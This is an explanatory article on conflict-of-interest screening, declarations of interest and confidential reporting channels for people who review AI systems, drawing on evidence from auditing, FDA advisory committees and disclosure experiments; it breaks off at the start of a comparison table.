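# Conflict-of-interest screening and confidential reporting channels for people who review AI systems

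## Who reviews AI systems, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Conflict-of-interest screening means checking, before someone judges a piece of work, whether money, loyalties or past involvement could bias their judgement. A confidential reporting channel lets a person raise a concern outside the normal line of management, with a recipient who must keep their name secret. Medicine, financial auditing and aviation have long used one or both. The review of AI systems is a newer field with few settled rules. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that no standards govern how they work with the companies whose models they test.

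A reviewer is anyone who judges an AI system's outputs, behaviour, safeguards or safety documentation, whether they are an employee, a contractor or independent. The developer is the company that builds the system. Reviewers matter more than they did a year ago, at least in principle. In September 2026, the heads of several large AI companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

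### The reviewers and what their verdicts change

Auditors separate some roles that tend to be combined in AI. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the auditing firm BABL AI, describes ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits. It distinguishes the party that owns the thing being examined, the party that commissions the examination, and the practitioner. The commissioning party may be a regulator or another third party, but in AI review it is usually the owner.

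Raters are probably the most numerous reviewers and individually the least powerful. Some score a model's answers or pick the better of two, and developers use the results to train the model or measure a new version. Other raters read conversations flagged by an automated filter and decide whether a user broke the rules. Often a supplier pays both groups and assigns their tasks, following the developer's specification. A single score has almost no effect, but many thousands together shape how the model answers. A single decision about a flagged conversation can lead to a user losing their account.

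Software now does much of the grading, but it still depends on human judgement. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If the people judging that sample are biased, software that matches their judgements will have the same bias.

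Red-teamers attack a system to find out what harm it will do or assist. Many are experts in fields such as biology or cybersecurity who do this on the side. When OpenAI (2023) recruited for its Red Teaming Network, it offered to pay members, whose work might take as little as five hours a year, and it chose who would work on each project. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements. Their findings informed OpenAI's risk assessments, and OpenAI published many of the findings in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its call for applicants, OpenAI also listed "No conflicts of interest" among the selection criteria but did not explain what would count as one.

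Company safety staff are the reviewers closest to the decision to continue training or release a model. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* describes someone who checks the quality of red-team reports and helps turn them into "concise risk calls". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual sequence. An internal team first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, and staff then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The developer funds and assigns all of this work and makes the final decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off too early to keep a launch on schedule.

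Outside evaluators and auditors include nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with commercial firms and government institutes in Britain and the United States. An evaluator measures what a system can do or tends to do. An auditor, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, systematically examines evidence to establish whether a company's claims are accurate or whether it meets a standard. Outside reviewers may check the developer's own tests, run different ones, or provide expertise the developer lacks. Providing expertise is closer to consulting than to scrutiny.

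Who pays for reviews of AI systems varies. NPR reports that METR told readers of one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but that it gets access to their products without paying for all the computing power it uses, which gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms. For evaluators who work inside a developer, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly while it discusses pilots with nonprofits that would fund themselves. Who chooses the reviewers varies less. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. An outside verdict can lead a developer to fix a fault, disclose it or postpone a release, but the developer still decides. Brundage and colleagues cite problems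 that the British and American institutes found and that developers then addressed before launch.

Arrangements for experts who advise public bodies vary by government. The public body typically appoints them and pays any fee, and their conclusions inform guidance, procurement or law, so they can affect many developers. Experts paid by a public body can still have private ties to the people they assess. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of engineered systems and has worked for the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have careers that crossed with those of the people they assess.

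### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition comes from medicine. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, Dennis Thompson described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in *Conflict of interest*, a research ethics training resource from TRREE). A US Institute of Medicine committee revised the definition in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary one.

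The change matters because one might look for a tendency in a person's record, whereas a risk belongs to the situation and exists before the person has decided anything. The committee said explicitly that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anybody. Rodwin objects in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the term had long had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy. He may be right about the history, but the distinction between primary and secondary interests still suits AI review because it is easy to apply to a new kind of work.

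The primary interest of someone reviewing AI systems is a sound verdict, such as a score that reflects the answer or a report that leaves out no dangerous finding. The secondary interest can be nearly anything else the reviewer wants. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to assessors who depend on regular contracts from one company, or who later take jobs at companies they assessed. They also mention share ownership. Some assessors come from AI companies, and former employees usually cannot sell their equity for some time, so they may still hold a stake in their previous employer when they start assessing.

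Most of these interests are not wrong in themselves. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought it reasonable for policies to concentrate on money because money is easier to count and compare than friendship or ambition, though not necessarily more corrupting. The *RCR Casebook* from the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that deals with research misconduct, describes non-financial conflicts, including the wish for recognition, as pervasive in academic research. Forum AI, which sells expert evaluation, argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that well-known experts are harder to capture than anonymous raters because their reputations are at stake. That may be true, but a reputation is also a secondary interest, and someone who has publicly predicted that a model will prove dangerous, or harmless, has a reputation that could suffer or gain from the result.

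Personal ties are the most obvious non-financial interest in AI review. METR disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations "have close personal relationships with AI company staff".

### Why a conflict is no accusation

Suppose a red-teamer owns shares in a developer and wrongly reports that its newest model gives no useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Her shares created a conflict of interest before she began testing. If they led her to stop probing sooner than she otherwise would have, she was biased, perhaps without knowing it. If she accidentally tested the wrong version of the model, she made an error that a colleague with no shares could also have made. If she knew too little biology to recognise a useful answer, she was not competent for the task. She committed misconduct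 only if she saw a useful answer and left it out to protect the share price.

These call for different remedies, since training helps with incompetence but does little about a reviewer's shareholdings. The Institute of Medicine's committee held that once a gift or stock holding has distorted a judgement, the matter becomes a different kind of offence that needs different procedures. The Embassy of Good Science's *Conflict of interest*, a research-integrity resource, likewise states that a conflict is not in itself a breach of research integrity. People who screen reviewers have most reason to worry about unconscious bias. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* suggests that it can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased people do not know that their behaviour has changed.

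People with a conflict of interest often say that they would never let it affect them, or that others should judge the decision and leave their finances out of it. To the first, the committee replied that research and patient care involve so many small judgements that nobody can reliably infer motives from them, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. To the second, it replied that most people who rely on the decision lack the means to judge it, and those who have the means may do so only after the damage is done. The committee was writing about doctors and researchers, but its second reply is if anything stronger for AI, because system cards often give little detail about how evaluators reached their results, and readers who cannot see the tests have little to go on except the evaluators' circumstances.

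For the same reason, the committee disliked the common contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts. The contrast implies that a conflict becomes actual only when somebody gives in to it. It also allows accusations based solely on an uninformed person's suspicion.

The committee graded conflicts of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Two of its criteria help distinguish between kinds of reviewer. The first is how much discretion a person has. A laboratory technician has less room to slant a trial than the scientist who runs it, and a rater who follows a fixed scoring guide has less room than the safety lead who signs off a release, even if both hold the same number of shares. The second is how many people the work affects. Medical practice guidelines can affect millions of patients, and an adviser who helps write national guidance on AI testing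 is in a comparable position.

### Recusal, reports and retaliation

Recusal means standing aside from particular work because of a conflict of interest. For example, an evaluator whose brother trains models at one developer leaves that developer's model to a colleague and keeps testing the others.

When a report is confidential, the recipient knows who wrote it but must not name them. For example, a red-teamer might tell her supplier's ombudsperson that a manager asked her to drop a finding. When a report is anonymous, even the recipient does not know who wrote it. A rater might, for instance, use a web form to send an unsigned note about scores that somebody altered.

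Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of danger or wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. For example, a safety engineer is a whistleblower if she shows a regulator the test results that her company left out of its system card. Retaliation is harming someone for raising a concern, such as when a supplier stops sending work to a contract reviewer because she questioned a grading rule.

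In real cases, the motive for a dismissal is usually in dispute. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for, in the company's words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed that. The public record does not show who is right, but one of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, a dismissal can discourage reports even when it was justified.

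### Why screening needs a reporting channel

Screening happens before the review and works only on interests that somebody knows about. A reviewer may leave a shareholding off the form, or fill it in honestly and then get a job offer from the developer halfway through the review. She may also have no conflicting interest but find that a manager wants her conclusion softened, or that her finding reached the right person and nothing happened. Even a thorough declaration of interests would not reveal the last two problems.

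SecureBio, which tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release but got four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and said so publicly. An individual rater or a junior member of a safety team lacks an organisation's public platform and may also be bound by a non-disclosure agreement. The Institute of Medicine's committee would call that person's position a conflict of obligation, because the legitimate duty to keep a confidence conflicts with the legitimate duty to prevent harm. Recusal does not help with this conflict, but a reporting channel that the agreement expressly permits would.

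Screening also cannot exclude everyone with a conflict of interest. Every member of a developer's safety staff draws a salary from the developer. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, estimates that the field outside developers consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR says that its recent conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias", which in effect acknowledges that some people with ties will take part. Their colleagues then need a way to report signs that those ties are affecting the work. Aviation offers a warning, although it involves manufacturers and regulators rather than AI companies. Brundage and colleagues count the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case of commercial pressure overriding safety concerns, and they conclude from aviation and similar industries that safety reporting works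 only with structural independence and protection from retaliation.

Without screening, a reporting channel would rely on colleagues to reveal, at some personal risk, a shareholding that the reviewer could have declared on a one-page form. Declarations also make reports easier to check, since it is hard to show that a reviewer hid an interest if nobody asked her to declare it. The people who receive the reports need screening too. The Institute of Medicine's committee required this of anyone who independently reviews another professional's decisions, and an ombudsperson with stock options in the developer would not pass.

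## Evidence that conflicting interests change reviewers' judgements

Screening takes time and can turn away scarce experts, so it matters how much secondary interests change reviewers' verdicts. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this in people who rate or evaluate AI systems. The evidence comes from studies of accountants, pollution auditors, doctors and paid volunteers. In some experiments, researchers randomly assigned some people to a conflicted position and compared their verdicts with other people's. The remaining evidence is observational, with researchers comparing people who already had ties with people who had none, and those groups may also differ in other ways.

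### Taking a side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked whether professionals can set a client's interests aside when the job requires it. They began with 139 full-time auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five short cases with no clear answer under the accounting rules, such as how to record the purchase of a loss-making football team. Half read that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for a potential outside investor.

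Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred. When the auditors gave their own figures for the disputed items, those who imagined working for the company again favored the company more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

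A gap of eight percentage points is fairly large for a few words at the top of a questionnaire, with no real client and nobody to answer to. The auditors also had reasons to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the study had no neutral group, so the gap could mean that the company's auditors were lenient, that the investor's auditors were harsh, or both.

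In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same packet about a company for sale. The agents first gave advice that both sides could see. Then each agent wrote a valuation for the experimenter alone, with instructions to be as impartial as possible and a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

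How the agents were paid made little difference to those private figures. Some received a flat $9, some received a share of their principal's gains, and some could hope for further business from the principal, but even agents on the flat fee leaned towards their own side. Pay did affect what agents said in public. Only 17% of those hoping for further business endorsed their principal's figure unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and most of the changes they proposed would have made the figure more extreme.

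In a third experiment with another 112 people, every agent received the flat fee. Some never met their principals, some sat next to them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with them about home towns and hobbies. The two sides' agents again disagreed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, but how well they knew their principals made no significant difference. The null results on pay and friendship need some caution, because each experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations, and about nine agents per combination is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The experiments also can't show how a large shareholding would affect judgement, because only a few dollars were at stake. Still, they suggest that being on a side is enough to bias someone, even without the money and personal ties that a declaration form usually asks about.

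The agents also underestimated their own bias. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought that their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were. Doctors seem to underestimate their bias too. In a survey described in the New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), 5% of radiation oncologists thought that gifts might affect them, while a third thought that gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. A reviewer's assurance that she can stay objective is therefore weak evidence that she can.

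Moore and colleagues acknowledge that none of their participants risked a lawsuit or prosecution, as real auditors do. They doubt that those threats would cancel the bias, because a penalty is distant and unlikely while the client is present. They also consider another explanation, that the agents may have repeated their public position in private to look consistent, without believing it. They reply that, if so, working professionals would probably feel more pressure to look consistent, and that people tend to come to believe what they have said in public anyway.

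### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Participants in laboratory experiments hold their roles for an hour. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment on a working audit market in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers choose who reviews their models.

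Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

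All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to the plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
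- From the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat readings, and less if they did not.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants still under the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of readings over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The four changes together cut such false reports by about 80%.

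Some of the audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme, where somebody else hired them and checked their work. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a review system, because it shows the scheme did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

Average pollution also fell at the plants in the new scheme, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Some false reporting remained. Auditors in the new scheme reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

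Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the scheme got all of them. The sample was too small to test the changes one at a time, and some would probably have failed alone. Central payment does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment prevents that, but without repeat readings a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. With repeat readings but no random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

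The accuracy bonus was the only part of the package that started at a different time. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed that season. People who want to pay AI evaluators from a common fund can therefore cite the Gujarat study as evidence for the whole package, but not for the fund alone.

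Moore and colleagues' volunteers stayed biased even when they were paid to be accurate, while better incentives made auditors in Gujarat far more truthful. The most likely explanation is that the faults were different. The volunteers seem to have believed their valuations. Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their readings were false, since they had not taken the samples, and people who knowingly make things up can stop when they no longer gain from it. The Gujarat scheme also ended the plant's power to hire and fire its auditor, whereas the volunteers were still acting as somebody's agent when they wrote their private figures.

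### Votes on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug. Members declare their financial ties, and the agency still lets many members with ties vote. Researchers can therefore compare how experts with and without conflicts vote on the same question, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

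Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. For those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were almost five times as high. According to The New York Times, members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the company, compared with 63% for those with ties only to it and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board and no other company's.

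Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were no more likely to favour it than members with no ties. The loyalties may cancel out, or an expert whom several companies want to hire may depend less on any one of them. We cannot tell from the voting data which explanation is right, or whether the ties caused the votes. A company may well invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already think highly of its drugs. That doubt applies most to the largest figure. It matters less when choosing reviewers, because someone with a settled view of the product is a poor choice however they formed it.

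### Would excluding people have changed anything?

Lurie and colleagues reached a less alarming result in an earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), which covered 221 meetings of the same agency's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. For the 76 meetings with a suitable vote on a specific drug, they recalculated the result without the conflicted voters and found that no outcome changed.

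The study came from the consumer group Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure and might have been expected to report the opposite. Lurie and colleagues did find some bias in individual votes. People with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting. The effect was stronger among people with ties to a competitor, although one would expect them to vote against a rival's product. Lurie and colleagues suggest that ties of any sort may go with a generally friendly attitude to industry. They found no significant effect for ties to the drug's own maker, but they had only 11 usable meetings.

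They also report that excluding conflicted voters would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because many of the votes went heavily in the drug's favour, and removing almost any voter from such a vote shrinks the majority.

The two studies of FDA committees can both be right, because a bias can be real in individuals and still almost never decide the result. On average, 13% of the participants in the meetings Pham-Kanter studied had a financial interest in a company whose drug was under review. In a committee of thirteen, about the usual size in the earlier study, that is one or two people. If a tie raises each one's chance of voting yes by 11 percentage points, the expected effect is about a fifth of a vote per meeting.

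Excluding reviewers with conflicts may therefore change little, and it can leave a committee without relevant expertise. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug that went ahead without a cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that also found conflicts had little practical effect on voting decisions.

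However, recalculating a vote without the conflicted members assumes that they influenced nobody else, though committee members talk before they vote. The FDA had also already barred people with very large investments, so the study could measure only the conflicts that the agency had allowed. Conflicted members can also decide a close vote. In 2005, outside the study period, a committee considered three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

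Lurie and colleagues concluded that people with large financial interests should not take part. They pointed out that 7 of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, which suggests that experts without conflicts can be found.

### When the sponsor runs the study

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the medical research network Cochrane, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. They concluded that sponsorship by the manufacturer leads to more favourable results and conclusions. According to posts about the review collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). The review covered 75 papers, but 19 of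 them, on the size of the benefit, reported their data too differently to combine, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

Lundh and colleagues also found that the usual checklists for spotting biased studies could not explain the difference. A study can pass every item and still be biased. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that Lisa Bero, a co-author of the review, and her colleagues listed the ways this can happen. These include how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study, chooses which results to publish and words the conclusions.

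Most of these are choices about the study, and some may be innocent, since a company might pay for trials of the products most likely to succeed. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence of how a conflict affects an individual reviewer's judgement. More direct evidence comes from six papers, in which conclusions agreed with results less often in industry-sponsored studies (a risk ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). This difference lay in how people described data they already had. The same risk exists when an AI company summarises test results in a system card, although nobody seems to have measured it there.

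### Why disclosure is not enough

The easiest response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it so that readers can, in theory, discount the advice by the right amount. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) describe a much-cited experiment in which advisers estimated the value of the coins in a jar and passed their estimates to other people, who earned money for guessing the value accurately. Advisers with a conflict earned more if the guess was high.

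Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, concluded that people who learned of an adviser's conflict did not discount the advice as much as they should have, and that disclosure could make the advice more biased. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), they examined two reasons why disclosure could increase bias. An adviser who expects the listener to mark her estimate down can raise it in advance to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. She may also feel that giving fair warning has earned her the right to push her own interest, which they call moral licensing.

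The finding has held up in part. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a direct replication by Sah in 2019 and classes it as successful. But Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people who received the advice. They did not discount the advice more, and their own estimates were not clearly higher or less accurate. That limits the harm, but it gives little support for disclosure, which is supposed to change what those people do.

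Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, so listeners know exactly how to respond to the warning. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he ran the original experiments, but the point is a good one. A reader who learns that an evaluator owns shares in a developer still doesn't know whether to adjust the evaluator's risk estimate by 5%, by half or not at all.

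A fair objection to the coin-jar experiment is that its participants were strangers with no reputation to protect, whereas real advisers get feedback, may face sanctions and often want to be hired again. Deck and Tracy built reputation into a version of the experiment and found that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse, but that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second finding depends on what the client wants. Someone guessing how much is in a jar wants the truth, but the plants in Gujarat wanted a clean report, and competition for their business helped drive the price of an audit below its cost. An AI developer could want either, depending on whether it is looking for faults or for approval.

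Disclosure could also discourage people from taking on conflicts that they would have to reveal. The medical evidence on this is mixed. Deck and Tracy cite research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both branded and generic. They also cite work finding that, in states that publish drug companies' payments to doctors, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose among those who had accepted more. At the FDA, a 2002 policy required committee members to reveal the type and size of their interests, and they almost always complied. Lurie and colleagues found that the policy had little effect on how many members had conflicts or how many stood aside.

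Disclosure is still useful. Every study of FDA votes relied on members' declarations, and nobody can exclude or double-check a reviewer whose interests are unknown. But disclosure alone doesn't correct a biased judgement, so readers have to adjust for the bias themselves.

### What carries over to AI review

The experiments on taking sides probably carry over best to AI review, because they concern a general habit of mind and used cases with no clear answer. Much AI review also involves such cases. Whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, for example, is at least as open to interpretation as the value of a small company. Safety staff at AI companies seem most at risk of this bias, since many of them help build a model's safeguards or prepare its launch and then have to judge whether the model is safe. The agents in the experiment were in a similar position when they argued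 for one side and then tried to value the company impartially.

Hiding which company's model wrote an answer makes it hard for a rater to favour that company, and it takes almost no effort. Auditors and committee members lack this protection.

The Gujarat results apply less directly to AI review. A second tester can often repeat a test on the same version of a model, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings, and this would catch invented results. It would be less likely to catch a red-teamer who stopped early and truthfully reported finding nothing, unless the second tester had enough time and access to look harder. Also, plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. An honest report on an AI model may have less effect if the developer alone decides what to do about it.

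The clearest lesson from the committee studies is that one biased vote in thirteen rarely decides the outcome. Many AI reviews, though, have a small team and a single person who writes the conclusions, so no majority can outvote her. Excluding a conflicted lead evaluator could therefore change the whole report, while excluding one conflicted rater would probably change nothing. Using a pool of raters doesn't protect against bias if they all share the same interest, for instance because they all depend on one supplier for their next task.

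The direction of the bias is harder to predict. The committee members with ties to competitors leaned towards leniency, so an evaluator with shares in a rival developer won't necessarily be too harsh. The sums at stake may also be much larger in AI, where an early employee's equity could be worth far more than a consulting fee. Experiments with $9 payments can't show how that much money affects someone's judgement.

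Developers and suppliers could measure some of these effects themselves. Where several raters score the same answers, a supplier that knew their financial interests could compare the scores of raters who hold shares in the developer with those of raters who do not. It could also tell a random half of its raters whose model they were judging and compare the two halves' scores.

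## Collecting declarations of interest from reviewers

Whoever writes a declaration form has to decide what to ask about, how far back to go and which amounts are too small to matter. Three sets of public rules cover those questions in detail. The European Commission's rules are the closest to AI review, because they apply to the scientific panel of 60 independent experts it appointed to help enforce the EU's AI Act. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has longer experience, with scientists who assess products such as pesticides and food additives. In the United States, a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, covers federal employees and many outside advisers. None of these rules cover raters or a developer's own safety staff, so a form for those groups needs some extra questions.

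### What to ask about

Shares and options are the easiest interests to state precisely. A red-teamer who left a developer last year may still hold options worth more than her salary, and an unfavorable report could reduce their value. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) includes questions about shares and "other stock" but does not mention options, so someone with unexercised options might honestly answer no. A form for AI reviewers should name options and also cover holdings in the developer's rivals, which could gain if a review delays the developer's model.

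Past jobs matter because people keep friends and loyalties at their old employers. Possible future jobs matter too, since an evaluator who hopes for an offer from a developer has a reason to please it. If she has an interview scheduled there, she already has a conflict, even if she never gets the job. US law treats an official who is negotiating for a job with an organisation much as if she already worked there.

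Some reviewers have ties to a developer without working for it. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) comments on draft EU rules for evaluators whom the Commission would appoint to test models. He writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He objects that the draft focuses on formal contracts and leaves out research funding, computing access and seats on advisory boards. For example, an academic whose experiments run on a developer's free computing credits would have a lot to lose if the developer withdrew them.

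It is harder to say whether reviewers should also declare money that went to their university. Candidates for the EU panel must declare support that they or their research institution received, but EFSA's rules do not cover an academic employer's wider funding. Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence*, a study of EFSA's previous policy, reports that scientists thought the risk low and the paperwork excessive. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties sees a much bigger risk in AI. Its *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that AI companies have spent heavily on academia to influence regulators indirectly, and that the Commission should eliminate conflicts on the panel because it cannot manage them. The scientists had an interest in avoiding paperwork, but they were right that a large university may not have the information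 to hand. A workable compromise is to ask about money that reached the reviewer's own laboratory or department.

Bonuses tied to a release date are mainly an issue for company safety staff. If a safety lead gets a bonus when a model ships by the end of the quarter, asking for two more weeks of tests could cost her that bonus. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment should not depend on the results. A release-date bonus has nearly the same effect as payment that does, because a bad result can delay a release.

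Self-review is easy to overlook because it need not involve money. An engineer who wrote a model's refusal filter should declare it before anyone asks her whether the filter works. Someone who wrote a benchmark should do the same before judging whether a high score on it shows a dangerous ability, since she would probably like her benchmark to matter. EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) requires experts to declare patents and copyrights but not authorship or publications, so a form copied from EFSA could miss the benchmark's author. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) partly addresses self-review on the EU panel by requiring the Commission to check whether hiring a panel member to evaluate a model would affect her independence in a task she already has on the panel.

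Family ties are usually defined narrowly. EFSA counts a spouse or registered partner, plus parents and children who depend on the expert financially. The EU panel counts all parents and children, but neither list includes a brother, an unregistered partner or a close friend. Those ties may matter most in AI, given the close relationships with company staff that METR disclosed. The Commission's form ends with a question about anything else that could undermine the candidate's independence, but a direct question would probably work better, such as "Does anyone you live with, or anyone whose job loss would upset you, work for this developer?"

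Raters who read real users' chats may recognise someone they know. Suppose a rater opens a flagged conversation and realises that the user is her former husband. He could lose his account because of her decision, and she is also reading things he never meant her to see. She could not have declared this in advance, so the task screen needs a button that lets her return the conversation immediately. She should not have to give a name or an explanation, because her answer would identify the user to the supplier.

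### Private shares and index funds

Reviewers can resolve the conflict created by a shareholding by selling it, but, as Koivula and Tlaie noted, people who leave AI companies often cannot do so for some time. Someone with shares in a listed company can usually sell them the same day, but a private company's shares have no public market, and the company can usually block a sale or buy the shares itself. Many employees can sell only when the company organises a sale, and the company sets the time and the limit. Options are even harder to dispose of, because the holder must first pay to turn them into shares and may owe tax on shares she cannot yet sell. If the company also decides which former employees may take part in a sale, a reviewer who used to work there has another reason to stay on good terms with it.

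Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding everyone with equity could leave too few qualified auditors. They recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and disclose any indirect interest. Everyone else on the audit would disclose any equity they hold.

A direct holding is a share or option in the developer. An indirect holding is held through something else, such as an index fund or shares in a company that has invested in the developer. The two differ mostly in size. Suppose a reviewer has $50,000 in an index fund that has 5% of its money in a developer's parent company. Her stake in the parent is $2,500, so if her report moved the parent's share price by 2%, she would gain or lose $50. A former employee with $2 million in the developer's own shares would gain or lose $40,000 if their price moved by the same percentage.

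Reviewers can have large indirect holdings in AI companies, for instance through a fund that buys only those companies. US rules exempt holdings of any size in diversified mutual funds, but exempt holdings in funds that concentrate on one sector only up to $50,000. EFSA exempts any financial instrument over which the expert has no influence. That test is simpler, but it could exempt a large investment in an AI-only fund, so the US approach suits AI review better.

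### Thresholds and look-back periods

| | EU AI panel | EFSA | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
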